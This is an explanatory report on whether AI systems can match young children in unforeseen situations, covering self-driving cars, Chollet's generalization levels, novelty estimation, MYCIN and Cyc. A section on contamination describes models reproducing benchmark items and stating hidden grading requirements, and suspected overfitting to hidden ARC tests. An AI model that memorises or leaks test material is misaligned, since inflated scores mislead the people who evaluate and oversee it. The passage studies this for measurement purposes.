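# Whether AI systems can be as robust as young children in situations their designers did not anticipate

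## The argument that AI cannot match a young child in new situations

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued that no AI system can be as robust as a young child in situations its designers did not anticipate. Here, "young child" means a child from birth to about age six. The critics say that engineers prepare a system for the cases they can think of and that it fails in others, while a child of three or four finds something sensible to do even though the case is new to the child too. They have made this argument about both programs that follow hand-written rules and systems that learn from data. Many of their examples involve self-driving cars, because almost anything can turn up on a public road.

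Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019) gives the example of a learner on a driving test who rounds a corner, sees a snowman at the side of the road and brakes hard in case it crosses. The learner rightly fails the test. According to the article, a self-driving car might well brake too.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell developed the point further in an essay for the magazine Aeon, republished by The Next Web as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). She considers what might lie in the road around a bend. A driver goes straight over a torn paper bag, swerves around broken glass, stops for a dog, and keeps going towards a flock of pigeons because the birds will fly off. The same driver might drive through a heap of snow but veer around a snowman. Sensors can measure the size and distance of all these objects, but the right response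 also depends on what each object is and what it will do next. Drivers know such things about snow, dogs and pigeons from common sense, without having studied them for driving.

Mitchell observes that cars without it brake for obstacles no person would stop for, and that the driver behind then runs into them. Rear-end collisions alone are weak evidence of this fault. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, lists a collision in Phoenix in which another vehicle hit a driverless taxi from behind after the taxi braked for a dog, which Mitchell would expect a person to stop for too. A better real-life parallel to the snowman is a story Mitchell retells in *Science*. A Tesla owner noticed that his car kept stopping abruptly at one spot, and then saw a billboard there showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. This is one owner's report on Twitter, but it illustrates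 the fault. The car's vision system recognized the stop sign but lacked the knowledge that a stop sign in an advertisement doesn't apply to traffic.

### Rules, examples and common sense

Suppose an engineer wants the car to drive past the snowman without slowing down. One method is to write rules: if an upright object stands within two metres of the lane, slow down; if the object is a snowman, carry on. The computer will follow both rules exactly, but someone had to anticipate snowmen to write the second.

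The other method is to train a model, which here means a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers collect examples, such as a million street photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the values until the function's answers match the marks. Nobody writes a rule about snowmen. If the photographs included many snowmen, none of them marked as pedestrians, the model probably won't label the next one a pedestrian. If they included none, the model's answer depends on what a snowman most resembles among the things in the photographs, and it may label the snowman a pedestrian because an upright figure with a head and a scarf looks much like a person.

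Training thus shifts the designer's foresight to the choice of examples, but does not obviously remove the need for it. The hope that learning would remove that need is nearly as old as the field. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes the researcher Friedberg, who wrote in 1958 that people must either understand an activity exactly enough to tell a machine precisely how to do it, or develop machines that can do it without such instructions.

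In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) reviewed both methods' long record on everyday knowledge for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The leading example of the hand-written approach is Cyc, a 35-year effort to put common sense into logical form. Gunning admired it but judged that it had still not become a generally useful service. Its symbols are all-or-nothing, unlike human concepts, and questions in ordinary English never match them exactly. His example of the learning approach was NELL, a program that had been reading the Web continuously since January 2010. Starting from ten to fifteen examples of each category and relation, it had gathered some 120 million beliefs, each with a degree of confidence. NELL scaled far better than Cyc, but its grasp of meaning was shallow, and it could do little beyond looking up answers.

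Gunning complained that Cyc is brittle. A brittle system performs well in familiar cases, but its performance collapses after a small or unplanned change. Robustness is the ability to keep acting sensibly when conditions differ from those a system was built for or trained on.

A good average does not establish robustness. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that driverless cars run by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting the kinds of crashes people normally report to the police. That is a strong safety result, but a fleet could achieve it by avoiding crashes caused by drunk or drowsy driving and still respond absurdly to something it rarely meets, such as a snowman.

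Common sense is everyday knowledge of objects, places and people, together with the ability to apply it to new cases. Gunning divides this knowledge into a general understanding of how the physical world works, a basic understanding of people's motives, and the common facts an average adult knows. In his examples, anyone can say at once whether an elephant would fit through a doorway, and nobody who hears "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" pictures a canyon in the air. A young child knows only some of the facts an adult does, so an argument about children has to rest mainly on their understanding of the physical world and people's motives, and on their ability to apply it. Mitchell adds that engineers cannot simply write common-sense knowledge out, because much of it, perhaps most, is unspoken and not even conscious.

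The education writer Stephen Downes, replying to Mitchell's essay in *How do you teach a car that a snowman won't walk across*, calls it a myth that there is a shared core of knowledge and that an autonomous car requires it. He thinks the people who have accidents that "nobody could have predicted" are those who trust their common sense and drive into a heap of leaves or a flock of pigeons. Whether people share a core of knowledge is a question for studies of infants. His claim that a car doesn't need one is harder to dismiss. A car that treated every heap as a possible hazard, and slowed gently enough not to surprise anyone behind, might do well on the road with very little idea of what a snowman is. Robustness and common sense are different, so the claim that robustness depends on common sense needs evidence.

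### The premises and the conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. First premise: an AI system performs well only in situations its designers foresaw.
2. Second premise: the world keeps producing situations no designer foresaw.
3. Third premise: young children handle such situations well.

Conclusion: AI cannot be as robust as a young child in situations its designers did not anticipate.

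The argument needs all three premises. The premise about the world excludes closed problems. In Connect Four, Chollet's example, an analyst can in principle list every position and prove what a program will do in each, so designers can anticipate every situation and brittleness never shows. Without the premise about children, the machine might have a weakness but no gap to close, because children might cope just as badly with unfamiliar situations. The child is a standard for coping with the unfamiliar, not for skill at tasks such as driving, so a fair test has to use tasks that child and machine can both attempt.

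The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in the First premise. If the word is taken strictly, a single success in an unforeseen case refutes the premise. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, March 2016* (2016) claims such a success. It describes half a dozen people leap-frogging through traffic in front of one of the company's test cars. The car had never encountered this before, but according to the company it behaved safely because its engineers had given it general abilities to detect road users and unfamiliar objects, instead of programming a response to each oddity. This is a developer's account of its own product, and avoiding people who are leap-frogging is similar to avoiding ordinary pedestrians. The example still makes the strict version hard to defend. It does not refute a looser version, that systems do markedly worse in situations their designers did not foresee. That version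 supports a looser conclusion, about how large the gap is and in which tasks, which experiments can measure.

The same post states the Second premise as well as any critic has. Waymo's engineers had staged hundreds of odd scenes on a private track, including a man leaping out of a portable toilet, and concluded that the real world "can defy even our wildest imaginations". Ten years later, journalists covering the company generally accept the premise. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a fleet in 15 US cities that keeps running into situations it has no script for, which engineers call "edge cases".

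Some of the examples may not count as unforeseen situations. Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, reports that on the Fourth of July at least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco, where more than 100,000 people had come for a show. The precise scene may have been new, but fireworks on that date are highly predictable, and a failure to handle them may have more to do with what the designers left out than with what they could not have known.

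### Who holds it

A World Economic Forum article (2017) supports the argument's first premise in the case of cars. It describes a serious problem that arises when a vehicle meets a situation its programmers "didn’t plan for", such as a truck driver failing to see a shuttle and backing into it. According to the article, the vehicle usually responds by stopping or pulling over. Designers prepared this general response for situations they could not specify, but stopping does not help a shuttle in the path of a reversing truck.

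Gunning's paper comes closer to making the whole argument. He writes that developers "must carefully train or program systems for every situation", which applies the First premise to both trained and programmed systems. He says the absence of common sense prevents intelligent systems from "behaving reasonably in unforeseen situations", communicating naturally with people and learning from new experiences. He calls this absence perhaps the most significant barrier between narrow and general AI. (DARPA's own programme page, *Machine Common Sense*, omits the "perhaps".) Gunning uses young children as the model to copy, listing what infants understand about objects, agents and places from birth to 18 months and proposing those milestones as targets for machines.

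He does not draw that conclusion, however. His paper makes the case for a research programme, and research agencies do not set out to fund work they think is impossible. He proposes two lines of work: a system that learns from experience, like a child, and another that learns from reading the Web, like a research librarian. He argues that progress in machine learning and in the study of infants has made the problem ready to tackle.

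François Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence*, stops at a similar point. He begins by describing AI systems as brittle, dependent on large amounts of data, and unable to cope when a situation departs slightly from their training data or their creators' assumptions, a description that covers both trained models and hand-written rules. He adds that such systems cannot take on new tasks without a good deal of help from human researchers. Chollet concludes that the field has been measuring the wrong thing. With unlimited training data, a developer can reach any level of skill at a fixed task, so the score is little guide to how the system would handle a situation "that the system creator did not plan for". He proposes a different kind of test and a scale of how far a system generalizes beyond what it has encountered.

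### Three meanings of "can"

Whether these sources support the conclusion depends on what "cannot" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. They may mean that today's systems are less robust than a young child, that systems built by today's methods will remain so however much data and computing power they receive, or that no possible machine could match a child. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and most of the researchers above seem to hold a view like this.

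Evidence about today's systems is the easiest to get and the fastest to go out of date. It consists of test scores, crash records and reports of particular failures. The snowman was a reasonable worry in 2019. In October 2025, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company was still extending its system to snowier weather. Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, reports that by March 2026 the company said its cars could already identify snowbanks and steer around them. That is the company's own claim, and a snowbank does not look like a pedestrian, so the snowman remains untested. Reports of failures also apply to a particular time. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed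 freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Equal scores on one test do not show that an AI system and a child would do equally well on an unfamiliar one. Mitchell recalls that in 2015 a group's AI system matched a four-year-old's performance on an IQ test, and the BBC reported that a machine had the IQ of a four-year-old. The system had been trained for a narrow purpose and had none of the general abilities that the test measures in a child. Chollet uses chess to explain the difference. A person who plays chess well must have learned it through a general ability to learn, so their skill is evidence of that ability, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers.

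Claims about today's methods need different evidence, both on whether a failure shrinks or persists as developers add data to successive systems and on what theory implies about learning from examples. Mitchell's essay is mainly about such claims. She thinks that more training data or more explicit rules will "probably" not solve the problem, and that machines may need the right innate knowledge and a chance to explore the world actively, as babies do. This is a forecast, and today's methods keep changing. The networks she describes learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. In 2018, Gunning was already pointing to networks that learn by predicting what comes next in unlabelled video, and a proof that labelled photographs are not enough would not apply to them.

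Past failures cannot establish that no possible machine could match a young child in new situations, because the next design might succeed. Only an argument from principle, such as one about the nature of computation or of minds, could support that claim. A single machine that coped as well as a child does would refute it. Mitchell, whose snowman example illustrates the argument, does not support the claim about every possible machine. She ends by imagining machines that learn like children and grow into teenagers sensible enough to drive, a hope that goes back to Alan Turing's suggestion in 1950 that a machine might learn as a child does.

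Experiments with children instead test the third premise. They matter equally whichever meaning of "can" is used, because if children coped badly with unfamiliar situations, they would be an easy standard for any machine to meet.

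## What makes a situation new to a system and to its designers

An experiment can show how a child or a machine copes with the unfamiliar only if the task is new to that child or machine. When testing a machine, the experimenter must also consider whether its engineers have already solved the problem for it. Chollet therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalization, his term for handling situations that differ from those encountered before.

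System-centric generalization is the ability of a learning system to handle situations it has not encountered. An engineer measures this by training an image classifier on a thousand pictures and then counting its errors on new ones. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The difference is clearest in a program that doesn't learn, such as one that sorts pictures by fixed rules an engineer wrote after studying a few hundred of them. The program itself has encountered no pictures, but testing it on the ones the engineer studied would be misleading, because the engineer used knowledge of them to write the rules.

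Chollet notes that the two kinds of novelty coincide if we count the developer as part of the system. That is the right way to count for the argument about children, because the objection there is that engineers do the system's thinking in advance. A child has no engineers, and for people Chollet looks to the evolutionary past instead, noting that people today handle situations that no human being met while the species was evolving. A three-year-old who works out how to swipe through the photographs on a phone would be an example, although the phone's designers tried to make this easy.

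### Four degrees of generalization

Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalize. The lowest level is for systems that don't generalize at all, such as a tic-tac-toe program that faces no uncertainty because it has worked through every possible game.

Local generalization comes next. It is the ability to handle new examples from a known range after training on a dense sample of that range. A classifier that has learned from many labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs generalizes locally when it labels a cat that was not among them. Chollet describes this as adapting to "known unknowns", because the engineers don't know which animal will come next but know it will be a cat or a dog. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) defines the term more strictly, counting an example as a known unknown only if a program could derive its correct label from those of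 similar known examples. A mirror image of a labelled street photograph would qualify. The paper classes all other unfamiliar examples as unknown unknowns.

Broad generalization is the ability to handle a whole field of activity, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example, which he credits to Wozniak, is a robot that can make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, where it has to find the cups and work out an unfamiliar coffee machine. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached this level. Extreme generalization, the highest level, is the ability to take on new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. The only examples he knew of were living things.

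Chollet's 2019 verdict needs updating. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper on a new test from the organization he co-founded, accepts that the latest reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training data than earlier models could, but adds that they still need extensive knowledge of the domain.

Chollet uses "robustness" as another name for local generalization, but in this report the word has its wider meaning. A cat-and-dog classifier that does well on new cats is robust in his sense, even though it may fail when shown a fox.

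He also tried to put a number on how new a task is. The generalization difficulty of a task is a fraction:

H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

The denominator is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a solution to the task. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that does so starting from the best solution to the training examples. A value near 0 means the training solution supplies almost all the information needed to solve the task, and a value of 1 means it doesn't help.

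In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) objects that these lengths depend on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes a length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. Suppose the two lengths are 1 and 100, which gives a difficulty of 1/100. In a language that makes both programs a million units longer, the fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from almost familiar to almost wholly new. Gurevich concedes that people could agree on a single language, but no computer can calculate the lengths in general. The ARC Prize Foundation uses a rougher version of the idea when it designs test environments. It treats two environments as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together.

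### Anticipated by the designers or present in the training data

Designers can fail to anticipate a situation they have encountered. Every engineer has seen fireworks, for example, but a team can still forget to plan for them. For a system that learns, it matters both whether the designers thought of a situation and, separately, whether the training data contain it.

| | Present in the training data | Absent from the training data |
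|---|---|---|
| Anticipated by the designers | A pedestrian on a crossing, for a car trained on many street photographs | The first snowfall, for a car trained only on dry streets by engineers who knew it would snow one day |
| Not anticipated by the designers | A question about removing a stuck ring with dental floss, for a chatbot trained on web pages that explain how | A snowman at the roadside, for a car whose engineers never thought of one and whose photographs show none |

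Engineers who expect a self-driving car to encounter snow can prepare for it even if they have no pictures of it. They can stage examples, write a rule, or keep the car in the garage when it snows. If they did not anticipate a snowman, they can rely only on the general abilities they have given the car. Critics of AI usually have this kind of situation in mind.

A situation can be new to a system's designers but familiar to the system. This matters most for large language models, which engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Nobody has read all that text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of the text used to train Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. At six bytes to a word and 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night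 would need more than three centuries to read that sample, which included only 1% of the text from the main phase of training. A question can therefore be new to the developers even if dozens of web pages in the training data contain both the question and its answer.

A good answer to such a question counts against the strict version of the First premise, but it isn't evidence that the system can handle something new to it. An outsider who sees only the question and the answer usually can't tell whether the question was new to the system.

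### Contamination and hidden tests

The same ignorance can spoil a test through contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had a procedure for filtering out test items and had reported results on ZebraLogic. They have since corrected the error.

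Reworded copies of test items are harder to detect in training data than exact copies. The team looked for training items that would teach a model to solve a given test item despite different wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of these reworded copies.

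The researchers tested how such copies affect scores by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the held-back half. It stayed flat on a separate test of detective puzzles, but this is a weak comparison because the model started close to guessing. When the researchers mixed in copies at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, scores on the held-back problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Those problems were new to the model in the system-centric sense, so a high score on new items can reflect practice on very similar ones.

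Some models can reproduce the tests used to evaluate them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep generating text after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and copied a misspelling of "example". It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, while a comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9% and 0%. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first place to last among the four. That penalty is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them, but the comparison shows how much leaked questions can raise a model's ranking.

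Test designers keep tasks secret, and Chollet insists that the tasks be unknown to a system's developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the skill may be the programmers' own, as with chess programs and with ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) analyses the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition whose organizers used 300 tasks that entrants had not seen, based on research into animal cognition.

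Researchers can also use a hidden set to check a public score. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that one system scored 76.11% on the public puzzles, which its developers had used for tuning, and 72.9% on puzzles they had not seen. The developers take the small gap as a sign that they had not fitted the system too closely to the public set.

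The ARC Prize Foundation is less sure that keeping puzzles hidden makes them new to a system. If they closely resemble the public ones, a company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. As evidence of such overfitting, the foundation cites its test of Google's Gemini 3. ARC's files represent colours by digits, and the prompt did not explain which digit stood for which colour, yet in its reasoning the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This shows familiarity with ARC's format, though not with any particular hidden puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on its competition, the foundation says that it cannot determine whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional. It now wants hidden tests to differ in kind from anything public.

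Keeping a test's requirements secret can also fail. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks an AI agent to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. The hidden grading program checks the range of each of the four voices, which the instructions never mention. When the researchers prompted the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so this example alone is weak evidence of a leak. A comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An automatic judge identified these cases, so they are only suspected leaks.

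### How often the world produces something new

The second premise is that situations no designer foresaw keep arising. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) uses the term "unknown scenarios" for situations that a vehicle meets in operation but its developers did not test, and predicts considerably more of them in city traffic. In an ordinary car, the human driver deals with them. Nobody can list these scenarios in advance, but it is possible to estimate how often new ones will occur.

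The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Sort the cases seen so far into kinds, and count the kinds that have appeared exactly once. Then:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

If a company has logged 10,000 cases, and 400 kinds of case appear in the log only once, the estimated chance that the next case will be of a kind not yet in the log is 400/10,000, or 4%.

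*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) explains why this works. A case in the log would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if no other case was of its kind, which is true of 400 of the 10,000 cases. The estimate is also fairly precise. The bounds in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) imply that the best estimate from 10,000 independent cases has a typical error of at most about 0.8 percentage points, whatever the mix of kinds.

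The 4% covers kinds of cases that are absent from the log, but the designers may have anticipated some of them. If the designers know what is in the log, the 4% is closer to an upper limit on the share of unforeseen cases than an estimate of it.

More data lowers the chance that the next case is new, but often slowly. In the invented example, suppose the unseen 4% consists of 40,000 kinds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any given case. The chance that the next case is new would still be about 3.6% after 100,000 cases and about 1.5% after a million. Each kind is so rare that it will probably not appear in the log, but there are so many kinds that new ones keep occurring.

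*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the failures of AI coding agents. The researchers took 5,001 recorded sessions of real programming work, had a language model describe what went wrong, and grouped the failures into 538 categories. In simulated testing on these sessions, the chance that the next session would show a new category of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. Their method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was under 10%. Progress was slow partly because the categories were so narrow. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, so the average category held fewer than two.

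They also prove that the chance of something new never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero. The proof assumes that cases keep coming from the same source. Researchers can't use a log from Phoenix to estimate the chance of something new in Boston in January, because the conditions have changed (a problem called distribution shift). The estimate also leaves out how much harm a new case would do. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, sampling cannot put a limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

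The largest difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of situation. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of recordings in kinds with too few examples rose each time. When they sorted another set of recordings more finely still, about 95% belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they see this as evidence that the problem is general. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because sorting any small collection finely enough will give a figure like that.

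The number of kinds of situation grows quickly as features combine. Burnell and colleagues imagine a car that drives well in clear weather but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. Its designers know about fog and bends but may never have tested the two together. Ten such features with five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations, and a log of 10,000 cases can contain at most about one in a thousand of them.

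If every such combination counts as a separate situation, the Second premise is certainly true. But the First premise is then false, since a classifier will usually label a cat correctly even if it has never seen that cat in that light. If the only category is "something is in the road", the designers have foreseen everything and the Second premise is false. The argument needs a definition between these extremes and must use it in both premises. Li and colleagues offer a workable definition, which counts a failure as new if none of the fixes already in place would prevent it. By that standard, the Second premise is very plausible for city streets and for agents that take requests from strangers, though nobody has yet measured the rate of new failures in a way that would apply across settings.

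Even a true Second premise leaves open how much the new cases matter. Pal and colleagues split a system's overall accuracy into two parts:

overall accuracy = (share of familiar cases × accuracy on them) + (share of new cases × accuracy on them)

Suppose 4% of cases are new and the system gets 99% of the familiar ones right. Its overall accuracy is about 97.0% if it gets half of the new ones right, and about 98.6% if it gets 90% of them right. These averages differ by less than two percentage points, so the new cases should be scored separately.

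## Whether a system can do only what its designers foresaw

The first premise, that an AI system performs well only in situations its designers foresaw, is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

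Lovelace's own examples show that she meant this more narrowly than it may sound. She pointed out that the engine could work out a formula that nobody already had in mind, provided people knew the series of operations to go through. One of her examples was the motion of the moon. Three astronomers' calculations had produced about 295 coefficients, of which only 101 agreed exactly, and 14 differed even in sign. She expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation, although nobody knew beforehand what the corrected figures would be.

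People had to supply the engine's procedure. The engine could switch from one process to another partway through, but only when a "specified contingency" occurred, so somebody had to think of the contingency first. Critics now make a similar point about hand-written rules for snowmen.

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in a 1950 essay on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence for a machine that thinks for itself, but had not shown one to be impossible. Turing also answered people who said that a machine can never surprise us. He said machines surprised him frequently, largely because he worked out in a hurry what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number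 with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried.

However, a program's ability to surprise its author is weak evidence that it is robust. It can surprise its author by failing badly, and a program that only turns numbers into other numbers faces no unfamiliar situations.

Turing's remarks on learning are a better answer. He proposed building a simple machine and educating it as people educate a child, and expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside. Lovelace's view would then look strange, because the teacher would not know how to order the machine to do what it did. Turing also explained how a machine could learn even though fixed rules determine everything it does. Learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, much as a country can change its laws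 without changing its constitution. In 1950 this was mostly a proposal. Turing had taught a few things to one such machine, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

### MYCIN and the limits of hand-written rules

The first premise fits the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy called them brittle because they were hard to extend "beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually did not recognize their own limitations. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958.

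His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and the physician typed single words or standard phrases in reply. Each of its rules specified an action to carry out if the facts collected so far matched a pattern. The action might be to ask another question or recommend an antibiotic. Used in this way, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

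McCarthy then listed what the program could hold information about, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were missing in a sense, because MYCIN took a patient's age and sex as input but could not compare one patient with another. This would have made it hard to adapt the program to learn from experience. When a user entered a bacterium that scientists had identified after the program was finished, it returned "unrecognized response".

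The worst failure McCarthy described involved cholera. If a user told MYCIN that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before that. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same paper, McCarthy traced such failures to the program's lack of knowledge about how events unfold in time. MYCIN went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what the treatment would do. It could not estimate when a patient might go home or what would happen if a doctor gave penicillin. The cholera case is harder still, because the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. McCarthy regarded finding a convenient way to express everyday knowledge about simultaneous events as a major unsolved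 problem.

MYCIN's builders could have foreseen cholera and added a rule for it. The case still supports the premise, because it shows that a program can match experts within the range its builders had in mind and give fatal advice just outside it. McCarthy also noted that a physician would presumably see that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for advice. MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense, so much of its apparent robustness came from the doctor.

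### The list of exceptions that nobody can finish

Adding a rule for each exception does not work in general, because any attempt to list all the conditions for an action to succeed leaves some out. McCarthy called this the qualification problem and illustrated it in *Circumscription* with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat.

Suppose a programmer writes the rule "if there is a rowboat at the bank, you can row across". The rule fails if the oars are missing, so the programmer changes it to require oars. It must also require rowlocks, which hold the oars in place, and the oars must fit them. None of these parts may be broken. Each condition removes one error but gives the program another fact to establish before it can conclude that anyone can cross. The rule soon becomes almost impossible to apply, and it is still incomplete. In a passage headed *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy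 imagines a tiresome listener who objects that the boat may leak and, when told that it does not, that a sea monster may swallow it.

McCarthy's remedy was to write a different rule: you can use a boat to cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. He called this assumption circumscription and expressed it in a formula:

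A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here P is a property such as "prevents the crossing", A is what the program has on record about P, and Φ is any candidate for a shorter list of obstacles. If the record remains true when Φ replaces P, and everything on the shorter list is an obstacle, the program concludes that there are no other obstacles. If no obstacle is on record, it concludes that the boat can be used to cross. If someone then reports a leak, it withdraws that conclusion. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because whatever follows from a set of facts still follows after more facts are added.

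Circumscription lets a program act without a complete list of possible obstacles, as people do when they get into a boat without checking for sea monsters. But the program still needs the knowledge to recognize an obstacle. If it has no fact connecting oars with rowing, it will conclude that a boat without oars is usable. McCarthy acknowledged that such a conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and suggested that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting. Designers therefore don't have to foresee what is wrong with a particular boat, but they still have to write down in advance the kinds of things that stop boats from working.

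### Cyc's attempt to write common sense down

The builders of Cyc, which Gunning found brittle, tried to supply enough of those facts for everyday life in general. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) begins with the weakness McCarthy had described, that large programs are brittle when they meet problems "not foreseen by [their] builders". Lenat and his colleagues observed that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out, and they wanted to give a program such knowledge rather than try to foresee every problem. It would include both the facts in an encyclopedia and what the encyclopedia's writers assume readers already know, for example that an object can't be in two places at once.

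Cyc was also meant to use analogies with remote subjects. It stored each concept as a record with labelled slots. The record for irrigating listed plants as the recipients and growth as the result, while the record for teaching listed students and learning. By matching the slots, the program could find that teachers distribute knowledge roughly as irrigation distributes water. In a larger example, bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If the program had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical equivalent, it could suggest creating one. Some matches are useless, such as the one between the twelve members of a jury and a dozen doughnuts.

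The team expected the work to take a decade. Lenat's progress report, also titled *CYC* (Lenat 1995), says that by 1995 a person-century of effort had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written statements of common sense. They include that you have to be awake to eat, that you can't remember events that have not happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books rarely contain such statements, because telling another person any of them would be confusing or insulting.

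Liu reports in *Cyc* that after 40 years the project had grown to 30 million rules and taken 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence that the system has general intelligence. According to extracts from Liu's essay in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat had expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, the program would begin to learn for itself by reading ordinary text and carrying out its own experiments. Liu writes that this never happened.

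Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) includes the company's account of a possible case of insider dealing. The program inferred that two people knew each other because an organizational chart showed that they had sat next to each other several years earlier. This is a modest example of a written rule proving useful in a situation that whoever wrote it probably had not foreseen. But people still prepared the system for each new job by interviewing experts and entering the client's documents.

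Cyc's record is harder to interpret. In 1995, Lenat asked how far a user would get with a simpler system that lacked everyday common sense. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, judge that researchers still have not settled this question. They also report great progress on tasks originally intended for Cyc, such as machine translation and understanding speech, much of it thanks to neural networks, automated agents and databases of linked facts. Simpler systems have thus achieved a lot, although they may have learned some common sense from text without anyone encoding it for them.

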